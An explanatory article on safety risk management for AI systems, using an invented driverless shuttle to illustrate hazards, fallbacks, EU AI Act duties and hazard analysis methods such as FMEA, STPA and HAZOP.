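# Safety risk management for AI systems: hazards, failures and fallback procedures

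## What safety risk management asks of an AI system

Safety risk management is the branch of engineering that deals with the harm a system could do when it fails or is attacked. Its practitioners estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be, and decide what the system must do instead of carrying on as normal. The discipline is older than AI, but learned components pose a new difficulty. Their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, so nobody can check them by reading the rules. For example, if a driverless shuttle's camera-based pedestrian detector misses a man stepping off the kerb at dusk, something else has to detect him and act in the second or two before the shuttle reaches him.

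The shuttle is an invented example and all its numbers are illustrative.

### The basic terms

Harm means injury to people, or damage to property, the environment or other protected interests. If the shuttle hits the man, his broken leg is the harm. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, in this case a shuttle moving towards a person it has not detected. The hazard exists before any injury, and often no injury follows, for example because the man looks up and steps back.

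A failure occurs when the system, or a part of it, no longer does what its job requires, whatever the cause. The detector failed because its job is to report people in the road and it reported nobody. A fault is the defect that causes a failure, such as a cracked lens, a bug in the image software, or a batch of training pictures with the wrong labels. A threat is a possible deliberate act against the system, such as somebody dazzling the camera with a lamp.

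These definitions closely follow *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a position paper for the security firm Trail of Bits. Khlaaf takes the account of failures from an international vocabulary standard for software engineering. In that account, an error (a person's mistake or a wrong internal state) shows up in the software as a fault, and a failure can result when the running system encounters that fault.

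Hazards and failures often occur separately. A detector that misses a pedestrian while the shuttle is parked at the depot has failed, but there is no hazard. The reverse case is more troublesome. The detector may meet its specification and still miss a pedestrian because the sun is low behind him. Engineers call the low sun a triggering condition, a circumstance in the world that makes the system behave hazardously although nothing is broken. A search for broken parts would not find it, which is a good reason to start from hazards rather than failures. Khlaaf gives the related reason that the path from a single failure to an accident is seldom obvious and can be hard to establish.

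Khlaaf also objects to the common use of "safety" in AI to mean that a system does what its makers intended, since a system can do that and still hurt somebody. In Khlaaf's example of automated driving, an ordinary system requirement might be that the vehicle takes the correct lane for its next turn. The matching safety requirement is that the vehicle must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Refining the first requirement would not produce the second, because the second is based on the effect on other road users.

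Safety work protects people and their surroundings from hazards the system creates, while security work protects the system from threats, meaning hostile people and conditions outside it. The shuttle example involves both, because the man with the lamp attacks a camera and the pedestrian gets hurt. Khlaaf therefore accepts that a threat can lead to a hazard or count as one.

Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is also how the EU's AI Act defines it. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people a day cross in front of the shuttle at dusk, that the detector misses one in 10,000 of them, and that one miss in twenty ends in a collision. That gives 73,000 crossings, 7.3 misses, and about 0.37 collisions a year, or one collision every two years and nine months. If the designers add a second sensor that stops the shuttle in nine out of ten of the cases that would have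 ended in a collision, collisions fall to one in about 27 years, even though the detector fails as often as before. The risk that remains after all protective measures is the residual risk. A lower speed limit would reduce risk mainly by making each collision less severe.

Risk estimates are rarely precise in practice. In Khlaaf's worked example for a language model, the hazard is text whose bias disproportionately harms or benefits particular groups. Khlaaf rates its severity as "critical" and its likelihood as "occasional", which means between one in a thousand and one in ten. A range that spans a factor of a hundred can still help rank hazards, but it would be of little use for deciding whether a particular fallback is good enough.

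Working out those figures is risk assessment, a systematic method for identifying, evaluating and reporting the risks of a system. Risk management is the continuous process around it, and Khlaaf complains that people often conflate the two. Even after an excellent assessment of the shuttle, somebody has to decide whether one collision in 27 years is acceptable, take responsibility for that decision, pay for the second sensor, and redo the calculation when the operator extends the route past a school.

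### Where the system may work, and where it can stop

The calculation above holds only for the place and conditions used in it. Safety engineers therefore write down an operational design domain, the conditions in which they have designed the system to work. For example, the shuttle's might be a fixed four-kilometre loop, at no more than 20 km/h, with working street lamps after dark and no snow. The developer's claim that the risk is acceptable covers only these conditions, so leaving the domain is itself a reason to stop normal operation, even if every component is working properly.

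The term comes from automated driving, and Khlaaf proposes extending it to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that an auditor who examines a model's general properties, without a stated use, cannot work out which harms to look for. General multi-modal models handle text, images and other inputs for almost any purpose, and Khlaaf calls evaluating their risk intractable unless someone defines such an envelope, because they have too many possible applications.

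A safe state is a condition in which the remaining risk is acceptable. For a robot arm, this usually means being at rest. A fallback is whatever the system or its operators do in place of normal operation, and in automated driving the stable, stopped state that a fallback aims to reach is called the minimal risk condition. A shuttle that stops on a level crossing instead of beside the kerb, where it would be safe, creates a new hazard. The designers must therefore choose a safe state for each situation in the shuttle's operating domain and check that the shuttle can reach it with whatever still works after the failure.

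### The expert group's questions of 2020

European policy adopted this approach in a questionnaire, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, which the European Commission published on 17 July 2020. The list came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel the Commission had set up in June 2018. According to the group's own page, more than 350 stakeholders took part in piloting an earlier version. The list covers seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability. The second, technical robustness and safety, is the relevant one here.

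The list's opening question is whether the system could have "adversarial, critical or damaging effects", for instance on human safety, in the event of design or technical faults, outages, attacks or misuse. It sensibly covers both accidents and sabotage, since either can hurt the pedestrian equally. (The list uses "threat" more loosely than safety engineers do, and includes design faults.) The expert group also asks whether developers have defined tested fallback plans for errors "of whatever origin", and whether they have governance procedures to trigger them. These procedures are easy to overlook, but a plan for stopping the shuttle is worthless unless a person or machine is responsible for deciding when to use it.

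The High-Level Expert Group on AI also asks about fault tolerance through a duplicate or parallel system, whether AI-based or conventional, and about a procedure for handling results with a low confidence score. It asks for a "stop button" or another way to abort an operation safely. It also asks how the developer will recognise that the system has changed enough to need a fresh review.

The list is a voluntary self-assessment tool. Organisations may use whichever elements they find relevant, and the group's members expressly decline to guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements. It consists of questions and provides hardly any methods. Developers should define risk metrics and risk levels, but the list does not specify what level would be too high. They should also test their fallback plans, but the list does not specify the test conditions, so the shuttle's operator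 could truthfully answer yes after one emergency stop in a dry, empty car park. The list is still a useful prompt for a team that wants to do the work, since it names most of what the team would have to settle, but a completed copy is weak evidence that anyone has done it.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

The binding version is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which places its main safety duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. As the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 9* page has it, the provider must run a risk management system as a continuous, iterative process over the whole life of the AI system. The steps are close to the ones above:

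- identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate further risks that come to light in data from the system's service;
- adopt targeted measures against the risks.

The measures have an order of preference. The provider should first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then mitigate and control the risks that remain, and finally inform and, where appropriate, train the people who will use the system. A warning in the manual is therefore not an acceptable substitute for a better design that would have removed the hazard. Before release, the provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, so that no one can set the thresholds after seeing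 the results.

Article 9 goes further than the expert group's list on residual risk. Both the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system must be "judged to be acceptable". Low average risk can therefore no longer compensate for an unacceptable risk from one hazard. However, the article gives no figure for "acceptable", and it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information.

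Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. They must also withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article lists attacks specific to learned components, such as tampering with training data or crafting inputs to make a model err. Providers *may* achieve robustness through redundancy, which *may* include backup or fail-safe plans, so a provider who reaches the required resilience another way needs no fallback under that paragraph of the article. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges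 and shortcomings in these provisions.

The Act comes closest to describing a fallback in its preamble. *Recital 75*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the example of a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its own operation when certain anomalies appear or when it is working outside predetermined boundaries. The shuttle should likewise stop normal driving when it detects an anomaly or leaves its operational design domain. But a recital explains a law and creates no duty of its own. The firmest language in the articles is in Article 14, which requires, as appropriate and proportionate, that human overseers can halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. This works only if someone is watching and has time to intervene.

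None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed Articles 9 and 15 without changing their wording. It cites delays in technical standards and national authorities. The late standards affect the substance of the duties as well as their timing, because they are supposed to give providers the technical solutions that the articles leave open.

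| Kind of high-risk system | Example | When Articles 9 and 15 apply |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Safety component in the management of road traffic | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, Section A | Lifts, medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Products under Annex I, Section B | Road vehicles, aircraft, machinery | Not directly; the product's own legislation governs |

A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

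The shuttle is a road vehicle, so it falls in the last row of the table. Since 27 July 2026 the Act has required the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes implementing rules for AI safety components in vehicles. The European Parliament and Council expect the sector laws to incorporate matching requirements "in due course". Vehicle law already covers fallbacks in more detail than the AI Act does. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, has separate headings in its performance requirements for driving at the boundaries of the operational design domain, for driving under failure, and for the minimal risk manoeuvre and the resulting condition.

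International rules have moved in the same direction. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a regulation for driverless systems. The regulation follows a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Manufacturers must also run audited safety management systems over the full life cycle (UN News, 2026).

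### From hazard to revision

Voluntary or binding, these texts presuppose the same chain of work. For the shuttle it runs as follows, with illustrative details:

1. The hazard is a moving shuttle that has not registered a person in its path.
2. Its cause may be low sun, a cracked lens, a gap in the training data, or a man with a lamp.
3. The consequence is a collision at up to 20 km/h, and the analysts estimate how often it would happen and how badly it would injure someone.
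4. The fallback trigger is the defined event or threshold at which normal driving ends, for example a second sensor reporting an object within 15 metres where the camera reports none.
5. The fallback is to brake, come to rest clear of the level crossing, and call a remote operator.
6. Revision begins when the shuttle does something in service that the analysis did not foresee. The engineers enter the event in the hazard log, their record of each hazard with its causes, risk, protections, evidence and owner, and work through the chain again from the first step.

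## How hazards are identified

Suppose the operator of the hypothetical shuttle wants to raise its speed limit from 20 km/h to about 25 km/h (7 metres per second). Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it would increase by nearly 60 per cent, and the engineers would have to reassess the hazards before anyone rides at the higher speed.

They begin by describing the system. These details, and all the shuttle's numbers below, are illustrative. A camera sends images to a learned pedestrian detector, which reports the people ahead ten times a second. A braking controller, which follows ordinary written rules, uses those reports to command the brakes. The second sensor is a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A remote operator watches several shuttles by video and can order one to stop or set off again. The operational design domain is unchanged except for the new top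 speed. The shuttle carries up to ten passengers, some of them standing. Real low-speed shuttles also carry standing passengers without seat belts, according to Traffic Technology Today's account of a US Department of Transportation study, so a sudden stop can hurt people inside.

No method will list every hazard of an AI system. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports that over 100 safety analysis techniques are in industrial use, though analysts apply only a few of them regularly. The four described here all appear in a catalogue from the German car industry's association (VDA, 2025). They differ mainly in where the search for hazards starts.

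### FMEA: working up from the parts

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a description of the design. The analysts split the system into parts, record each part's function, and list the ways it could fail to perform that function (its failure modes). They trace each failure mode to its causes and to its effect on the whole vehicle. They then usually score each failure mode for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores into a risk priority number. On scales of one to ten, a cracked lens on the shuttle might score 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 and a lost radio link 4 × 6 × 1 = 24. The result is a ranked worksheet that covers every part.

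Each row of an FMEA table covers a single cause, which *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) names as a general limitation. A smeared lens may be tolerable while the lidar works, and a broken lidar may be tolerable while the lens is clean, but the two together can be dangerous, and neither row would show this. The ranking can also be misleading. In the paper's analysis of a car's collision-avoidance system, an attacker posing as a measuring device scored only 15 out of a possible 125, despite the highest severity rating, because the analyst considered the attack very unlikely.

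The bigger problem for the shuttle is the low sun. An analyst can write "misses a person" beside the detector, but a list of parts won't lead them to the time of day when it happens. Guidance from the University of York reports that FMEA, checklists and brainstorming have not proved particularly effective for automated driving, mainly because there are so many operating situations to consider. The usual choices for automated driving are HAZOP and STPA, both described below.

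### Fault trees: working down from the accident

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analysts start with one known accident or hazard and keep asking how it could come about. They join the causes with AND and OR until they reach basic events that they do not need to break down further. For the shuttle, a first tree might be:

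*no braking for a person = (detector misses AND lidar misses) OR controller fails OR brakes fail*

From this, the analysts identify the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the accident. The three here are both sensors missing the person, the controller failing alone, and the brakes failing alone. The second sensor therefore doesn't help if the controller fails. The designers could fix that by letting the lidar unit apply the brakes directly, and they can work this out without knowing any probabilities.

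Fault trees most easily go wrong in their probabilities. If the detector misses one person in 10,000 and the lidar, tested separately, misses one in 1,000, both will miss the same person once in ten million crossings, provided the two are independent. But heavy rain both blurs the camera's view and scatters the lidar's laser pulses. If the lidar misses one in ten of the people the detector misses, both will miss the same person once in 100,000 crossings, a hundred times as often. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several protections at once, and a fault tree includes it only if someone has identified that cause.

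Fault trees suit hazards that the team already knows about. They are a poor way to discover new ones, because the team must identify the top event (the hazard being analysed) before building the tree. They also handle timing awkwardly, because they treat each component as either working or failed, and a brake command that arrives a second late fits neither category.

### HAZOP: deviations from what should happen

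A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts from the system's intended behaviour. A team of five or six people with a leader usually carries it out. They combine each function or flow of information in the design with a fixed list of guidewords to identify possible deviations, then ask what each deviation would mean, what might cause it and what would protect against it.

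*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) used a five-guideword variant for computer-based systems. The following worksheet applies the same guidewords to one of the shuttle's flows, "the detector reports the position of each person ahead".

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No report of a person in the road | Low sun behind him | No braking |
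| Commission | A report of a person who is not there | Life-size photograph on the side of a bus | Hard braking; standing passengers fall |
| Early | A report of a person still well clear of the road | Child running behind a fence | Needless stop, perhaps on the level crossing |
| Late | The report arrives half a second late | Overloaded processor | 3.5 metres more travelled before braking |
| Value | Position wrong by two metres | Camera knocked out of line | Controller treats the person as standing on the pavement |

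Three of the five rows involve no broken part. An analyst working from a parts list would have difficulty identifying the cases involving the sun, the photograph and the running child. The guideword "commission" prompts the analyst to consider the standing passengers.

Stefanakos and colleagues had similar results when they combined the guidewords with STPA to analyse a prototype two-armed robot that supports patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays. Many hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and people misreading the state of the system, without any component failing. They turned these findings into requirements that make the robot's safety depend less on correct human timing. They warn that the results depend on how inventive the analysts are and how closely the finished system follows the design they analysed. A HAZOP team also looks at one flow at a time,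 so it can miss hazards that need two deviations together.

### STPA: unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) since 2004. It is based on the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, whether or not anything has failed. Analysts first agree which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback going up. In the shuttle's diagram, the remote operator is above the braking controller, which is above the brakes.

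The core of the method is to go through every command and look for four kinds of unsafe control action.

| Kind | Braking controller: "brake" | Remote operator: "set off again" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No command with a person in the path | Shuttle left standing on the level crossing |
| Wrongly given | Hard braking for a shadow while passengers stand | Given with a child just in front of the bumper |
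| Mistimed | Given when the person is closer than the braking distance | Given on the basis of video that is two seconds old |
| Wrong duration | Brakes released while the person is still in front | Override held on after the shuttle has passed the obstacle |

The analysts then work out how each unsafe control action could happen. For example, the shuttle's controller could release the brakes too soon because of an error in its record of where people are, which STPA analysts call its process model. Suppose the controller deletes anyone the detector has not reported for half a second. If a woman walks right up to the stationary shuttle, she drops out of the camera's view, the controller deletes her from the record, and the shuttle moves off, even though the camera, detector, controller and brakes have all met their specifications. The analysis produces a new requirement, for example that the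 controller must keep a person in its record until the lidar shows that the space is empty.

*Operational safety hazard identification methodology for automated driving systems fleets* applied STPA, fault trees and another method to fleets with no safety driver. Its results emphasise the fleet operator's role in preventing and mitigating incidents, which an analysis of the vehicle alone would leave out.

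STPA has no step for rating how severe or likely a hazard is, as Sulaman and colleagues point out, so the team needs another way to decide what to fix first. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), researchers have found STPA potentially useful but too slow for rapid development, and developers often lack the expertise. The analysis also misses any controller left out of the diagram, and a team could easily leave out the technician who updates the detector at night.

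### ISO 21448: hazardous with nothing broken

No part failed in the cases of the low sun, the photograph on the bus and the woman at the bumper. For road vehicles, such cases fall under ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers functions that work as designed but whose design is inadequate, as well as misuse that the designers could have foreseen. An older companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctioning electronics.

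A separate standard is useful because ordinary hazard analysis does not search for these cases. *Missing no Interaction* makes this point about event trees, which trace what could follow from a starting event. Event trees help an analyst work out how likely a given situation is to lead to a hazard, but they do not help to identify the possible situations.

Under ISO 21448, the engineers look for combinations of an insufficiency and a triggering condition. An insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit on performance, such as a detector that performs poorly in strong backlight. The triggering condition could be low sun at the end of a westbound street. Neither is harmful without the other, so the team can improve the detector or change the operational design domain to keep the shuttle off that street in the last 40 minutes before sunset.

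The standard also divides the scenarios a vehicle could meet into four areas, according to whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult crosses in daylight and the shuttle stops | A man crosses with low sun behind him and the detector misses him |
| **Unknown** | A man crosses under a large umbrella; nobody has tested this, but the detector would cope | Two people carry a wardrobe across the road, and the detector would report neither of them |

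An unknown scenario becomes known once somebody writes it down, so the bottom row gives examples the team had not yet thought of. The team aims to make the two unsafe areas as small as is reasonable. It can reduce the known one through ordinary engineering, but it has to search for unknown unsafe scenarios through simulation, varied track tests and driving on real roads.

Road testing alone finds rare scenarios very slowly. If a dangerous scenario comes up once in 10,000 trips, 1,000 test trips have less than a ten per cent chance of meeting it. In *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, Yang, Di and colleagues say that guaranteeing an automated vehicle's safety by testing would take billions of miles, and they propose using STPA to characterise the four SOTIF areas instead.

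Some methods suit hazards of this type better than others. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) includes a preliminary expert rating, according to which STPA and HAZOP can both cover them, while nobody had yet applied FMEA to them. ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards. Deliberately dazzling the camera with a lamp is therefore outside its scope, although the detector may fail in the same way as it does in low sun.

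### How many hazards each method finds

Leveson and her colleague John Thomas, who developed STPA, say it takes less time and finds more causes than the older methods. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) repeats this claim. Sulaman and colleagues noted in 2017 that most of the favourable comparisons came from people who had helped develop the method. Two comparisons by outsiders have usable numbers.

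Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran an experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, split into three groups of seven. Each group analysed three systems: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time. The researchers counted software safety requirements, which are rules the software must obey, rather than hazards.

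| Method | Average share of all reported requirements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness and time were statistically significant. STPA produced more but was slower, which contradicts the claim about time, at least for beginners. Per minute, the STPA groups produced only about a tenth more than the FMEA groups. The percentages add up to 100 because each is a share of what the students reported with all three methods. Nobody had a complete list of what there was to find, so a method could score 44 per cent and still miss most of what matters.

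Sulaman and colleagues studied a system closer to the shuttle, which detects obstacles in front of a car, warns the driver and brakes if the driver does not respond. One of them had already analysed it with STPA for an earlier paper, and another then carried out the FMEA from the same documents without looking at the earlier results. The STPA produced 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. They report that 13 were common to both, with nine found only by STPA and eight only by FMEA. In their list of matches, however, two STPA hazards each match two FMEA entries, so the 13 shared FMEA entries correspond to 11 STPA hazards, and 11 rather than nine were found only by STPA.

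On that count there were 30 distinct hazards. FMEA alone would have missed 11 of them, and STPA alone would have missed eight. The two methods found broadly similar types of hazard, although STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing signals. Neither found any hazard from human error, possibly because the system involves little human input. Only one analyst used each method, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the analyst, and the FMEA analyst had 20 years of industrial experience.

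Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, used a model of how readily people accept a technology to judge four methods on an automatic emergency brake, and discussed how to combine the methods. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, did analyse a product with learned components, an image generator for artists, using both FMEA and STPA. Each analysis of one stage, such as preparing the training data, took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. The paper calls the exercise illustrative, and the same people did both analyses. The numbers support using two methods that start from different places, but they are little help in choosing the best pair for a learned detector.

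### Khlaaf's objection, and two replies

Khlaaf argues that FMEA and fault trees are the wrong tools for AI systems. They come from hardware engineering, where parts fail at random and at rates that engineers can measure. With enough brake valves, for example, engineers can estimate the average time between failures as valves wear out. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from the design and recur under the same conditions until someone changes the design. Khlaaf holds that learned models have the same problem, and that it is worse because they are larger, more complex and harder to predict. Looking for random failures would not uncover the design problems that make these systems fail.

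The standard remedy for random failures is a spare. But if the company fits the shuttle with a second, identical camera and detector, both will miss the man in front of the low sun, because they have the same weakness and receive nearly the same picture. An FMEA that assigned the detector a failure rate, as if it were a valve, would greatly overstate the benefit of the spare.

Khlaaf still accepts FMEA as a check for component defects within a wider analysis of the whole system, and recommends the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, as a basis. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the IET, a British engineering body, is less critical of the old methods but agrees that conventional good practice leaves a gap for AI, which developers must fill with other safety arguments.

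The objection seems right about failure rates, but it is weaker against the search for causes. A fault tree without numbers still showed that the controller could defeat both sensors. A systematic failure can also have a meaningful frequency, because the conditions that trigger it occur only some of the time. The figure of "one person in 10,000" depends on the detector, the light, the street and the people on this loop. It is no longer valid once the company changes the route or retrains the detector, which is a good reason to record the operational design domain next to every such number.

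One attempt to rescue the older methods comes from the science division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, proposes to adapt four of them and use them together:

- HAZOP gets new guidewords such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift".
- Failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, a version of FMEA that ranks the failures, gets new failure modes such as contaminated training data.
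- Fault trees get branches for algorithmic failures and for failures that tend to occur together.
- Layers of protection analysis, in which engineers count the independent safeguards between an initial event and the harm, gets a check on whether the safeguards really are independent.

Chambers tried this on a small self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory and uses cameras and lidar. Under "misinterpretation", the HAZOP worksheet lists the vehicle mistaking a reflective floor for open space because of glare. This is a systematic failure with a triggering condition, which Khlaaf would expect a hardware method to miss. The fault tree includes "insufficient or biased training data" twice as a basic event, so one weakness in the data can cause two apparently separate failures. The protection worksheet includes a warning that the vehicle's anomaly detector may fail together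 with the main system if both were trained on similar data.

The scores are less convincing. Misreading the surroundings gets 9 × 5 × 7 = 315, while an attack on the sensors gets 10 × 2 × 8 = 160, the lowest total of the four failure modes in the worksheet despite having the highest severity. The presentation gives no reason for scoring unfamiliar lighting a five for occurrence, and Khlaaf's objection applies fully to that score. The new guidewords are therefore the most useful part of the proposal, and a team could adopt them now. Chambers presents the approach as an initial step that could suit simple AI systems, and left hardware faults out of the case study. HSE funded the work, but the conclusions are not necessarily HSE policy.

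*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) presents a process-oriented hazard analysis (PHASE) that does not use failure rates. It is a step-by-step guideline that adapts STPA to AI systems for people with no training in system safety. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon developed it through three case studies that covered linear regression, reinforcement learning and image generation. One case was a system being designed in the Netherlands to predict late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. The researchers found that the main concepts and steps of STPA applied to AI systems with a few adaptations.

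PHASE addresses Khlaaf's point by including the people who build the system. Each unsafe control action has five parts: who gives the command, what the command is, how it goes wrong, in what context, and which hazard follows. In the shuttle example, the data team (who) does not supply (how) new training images (what) after the route moves to a darker street (context), so the shuttle may drive towards people it has not detected (hazard). The failure is systematic, and the analysis identifies the team whose decision caused it and who can correct it.

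The evidence for PHASE is still limited. The researchers ran the case studies themselves and drew their conclusions largely from reflecting on them, and four people tried out an early draft of the guideline. Like STPA, PHASE does not produce a ranking. For the shuttle, it would be sensible to use STPA and the extended guidewords to look for hazards, a fault tree to check combinations, and FMEA only for the brakes, wiring and lenses, which do wear out at random.

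### One row of the hazard log

The results go into the hazard log. Here is an illustrative row for the shuttle, turned on its side to fit the page.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Shuttle does not brake for a person in its path |
| Causal scenario | A man steps off the kerb with low sun behind him. The detector reports nobody, so the controller sends no brake command. No part is broken. |
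| People exposed | The pedestrian; up to ten passengers, some standing, if the shuttle stops hard; a cyclist close behind |
| Risk | Open: the estimate made for 20 km/h does not hold at 7 m/s |
| Preventive control | No service on the westbound street in the last 40 minutes before sunset; more low-sun images in the training data |
| Monitor | Lidar unit, which compares its own readings with the detector's reports ten times a second |
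| Fallback trigger | Lidar shows an object in the path within 15 metres where the detector reports none |
| Fallback | Lidar unit applies the brakes directly; shuttle comes to rest clear of the level crossing and calls the remote operator |
| Verification test | Closed track at 7 m/s, with a bright lamp as the sun and adult and child dummies, on dry and wet surfaces; shuttle must stop short of the dummy in all 60 runs |
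| Owner | The company's head of vehicle safety, by name |
| Reopen the row if | The speed limit, route, camera or lidar changes; engineers retrain the detector; or the fallback starts in service because of a real person |

The last entry includes fallbacks that worked. If the lidar stops the shuttle in front of a real pedestrian, nobody gets hurt, but the detector missed someone and the engineers should find out why. The owner is one named person because a department can more easily leave a row open for a year.

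The row covers only one causal scenario, so the cracked lens, the mislabelled training pictures and the man with the lamp each need their own row. The lidar and the brakes may serve for all of them, but cleaning the lens or adding training pictures would address only some of the causes.

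## Where failures come from when nobody attacks

Every row in the hazard log needs a cause, and some causes are easier to detect than others while the system is running. A monitor is a part that watches the system or its surroundings for signs of a developing hazard, and a fallback trigger has to be something a monitor can measure. If a cause produces nothing measurable, it can't trigger a fallback, so the engineers must either remove it beforehand or add a protection that works without detecting it.

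### Causes built in before service

The first source of failure is an incomplete specification. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), a paper from a German institute for occupational safety, argues that specifications for complex tasks and surroundings will inevitably be somewhat vague and incomplete. Suppose the shuttle's specification defines a pedestrian as a person on foot. A child on a scooter falls outside the definition, so the team collects no pictures of scooters and writes no test for them. Monitors based on the same specification would miss the child too.

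Giving a system a simpler task sometimes reduces the risk of failure. In the paper's example, a robot arm must not grab a person. Recognising people is difficult because they vary so much, but engineers can fully specify a set of workpieces and let the arm grip only those.

Training data partly specify what a learned component should do, so a gap in the data acts much like a gap in the specification. A model trained on photos from social networks may fail to recognise workers in protective equipment. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that standard detectors find light-skinned pedestrians more reliably than dark-skinned ones. Average scores can hide such differences. If the shuttle's detector misses one person in 50 from a group that makes up 2 per cent of pedestrians, and one in 1,000 among everyone else, its overall miss rate is still only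 about 1.4 in 1,000 (illustrative figures).

Wrong labels can be even harder to find. If the people labelling the pictures mark pedestrians under umbrellas as background, the detector learns to ignore them. If they label the test pictures the same way, each miss counts as a correct answer. The shuttle then runs without any sign of trouble, and the team would have to relabel a sample independently to find the problem.

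### Causes that appear in service

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data used to train a learned component. Such inputs often come from data drift, a gradual or sudden change in what the system receives, for example when winter comes or a technician fits a different camera. A monitor can sometimes detect drift by comparing the brightness or other properties of new images with those of the training images.

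Concept drift is harder to notice, because the correct answer changes while the inputs may look the same. In an example from *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, a model judges how close a worker may safely come to a machine, and then somebody increases the machine's speed. The shuttle has the same problem when its speed limit rises, because it needs more distance to stop. A monitor that checks only the images would not detect the change.

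Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, but a low score can't be relied on to trigger a fallback, because unfamiliar inputs can get high scores. The score often reflects how far an input lies from the decision boundary, the line the model has learned between one class and another. Where training examples are sparse, the position of that line is unreliable, so the distance from it means little. The problem is worse when a detector misses a pedestrian, because it may produce no score to check. The shuttle therefore uses the lidar as its monitor instead of a confidence score.

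Ordinary software and hardware faults are usually the easiest to notice. A dead camera sends no pictures, and a crashed program stops producing its ten reports a second. But radiation can flip a bit in memory and leave the detector running with slightly wrong numbers. Learned models partly absorb such errors, but *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* warns that nobody can reliably predict how much. Parallel processors also make timing bugs more likely, and some of these disappear when an engineer attaches a debugging tool.

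Messages that arrive late, twice or in the wrong order are harder to detect than a complete loss of communications. A repeated video frame might show the shuttle's remote operator an empty road after a child has stepped into it. A monitor can catch these errors if the shuttle adds a sequence number and a timestamp to every frame.

People cause failures through misuse and over-reliance. Fourteen passengers in a shuttle built for ten may lengthen its braking distance, and the shuttle would need a weight sensor or a cabin camera to detect the overload. A remote operator who has approved 500 restarts without incident may approve the next one without looking, and the company would have no record of this unless it monitors the operator's attention.

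Updates can bring back any of these problems. A retrained detector may have a higher average score and do better in low sun, but be worse at detecting children. The team can look for such changes before release by running both versions on the same recordings and examining every disagreement. Systems that keep learning in service have no single release at which to do this, and they can drift from their original specification.

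| Origin | Trace while the system runs | Possible fallback trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete specification | None from the parts built to it | An independent sensor disagrees |
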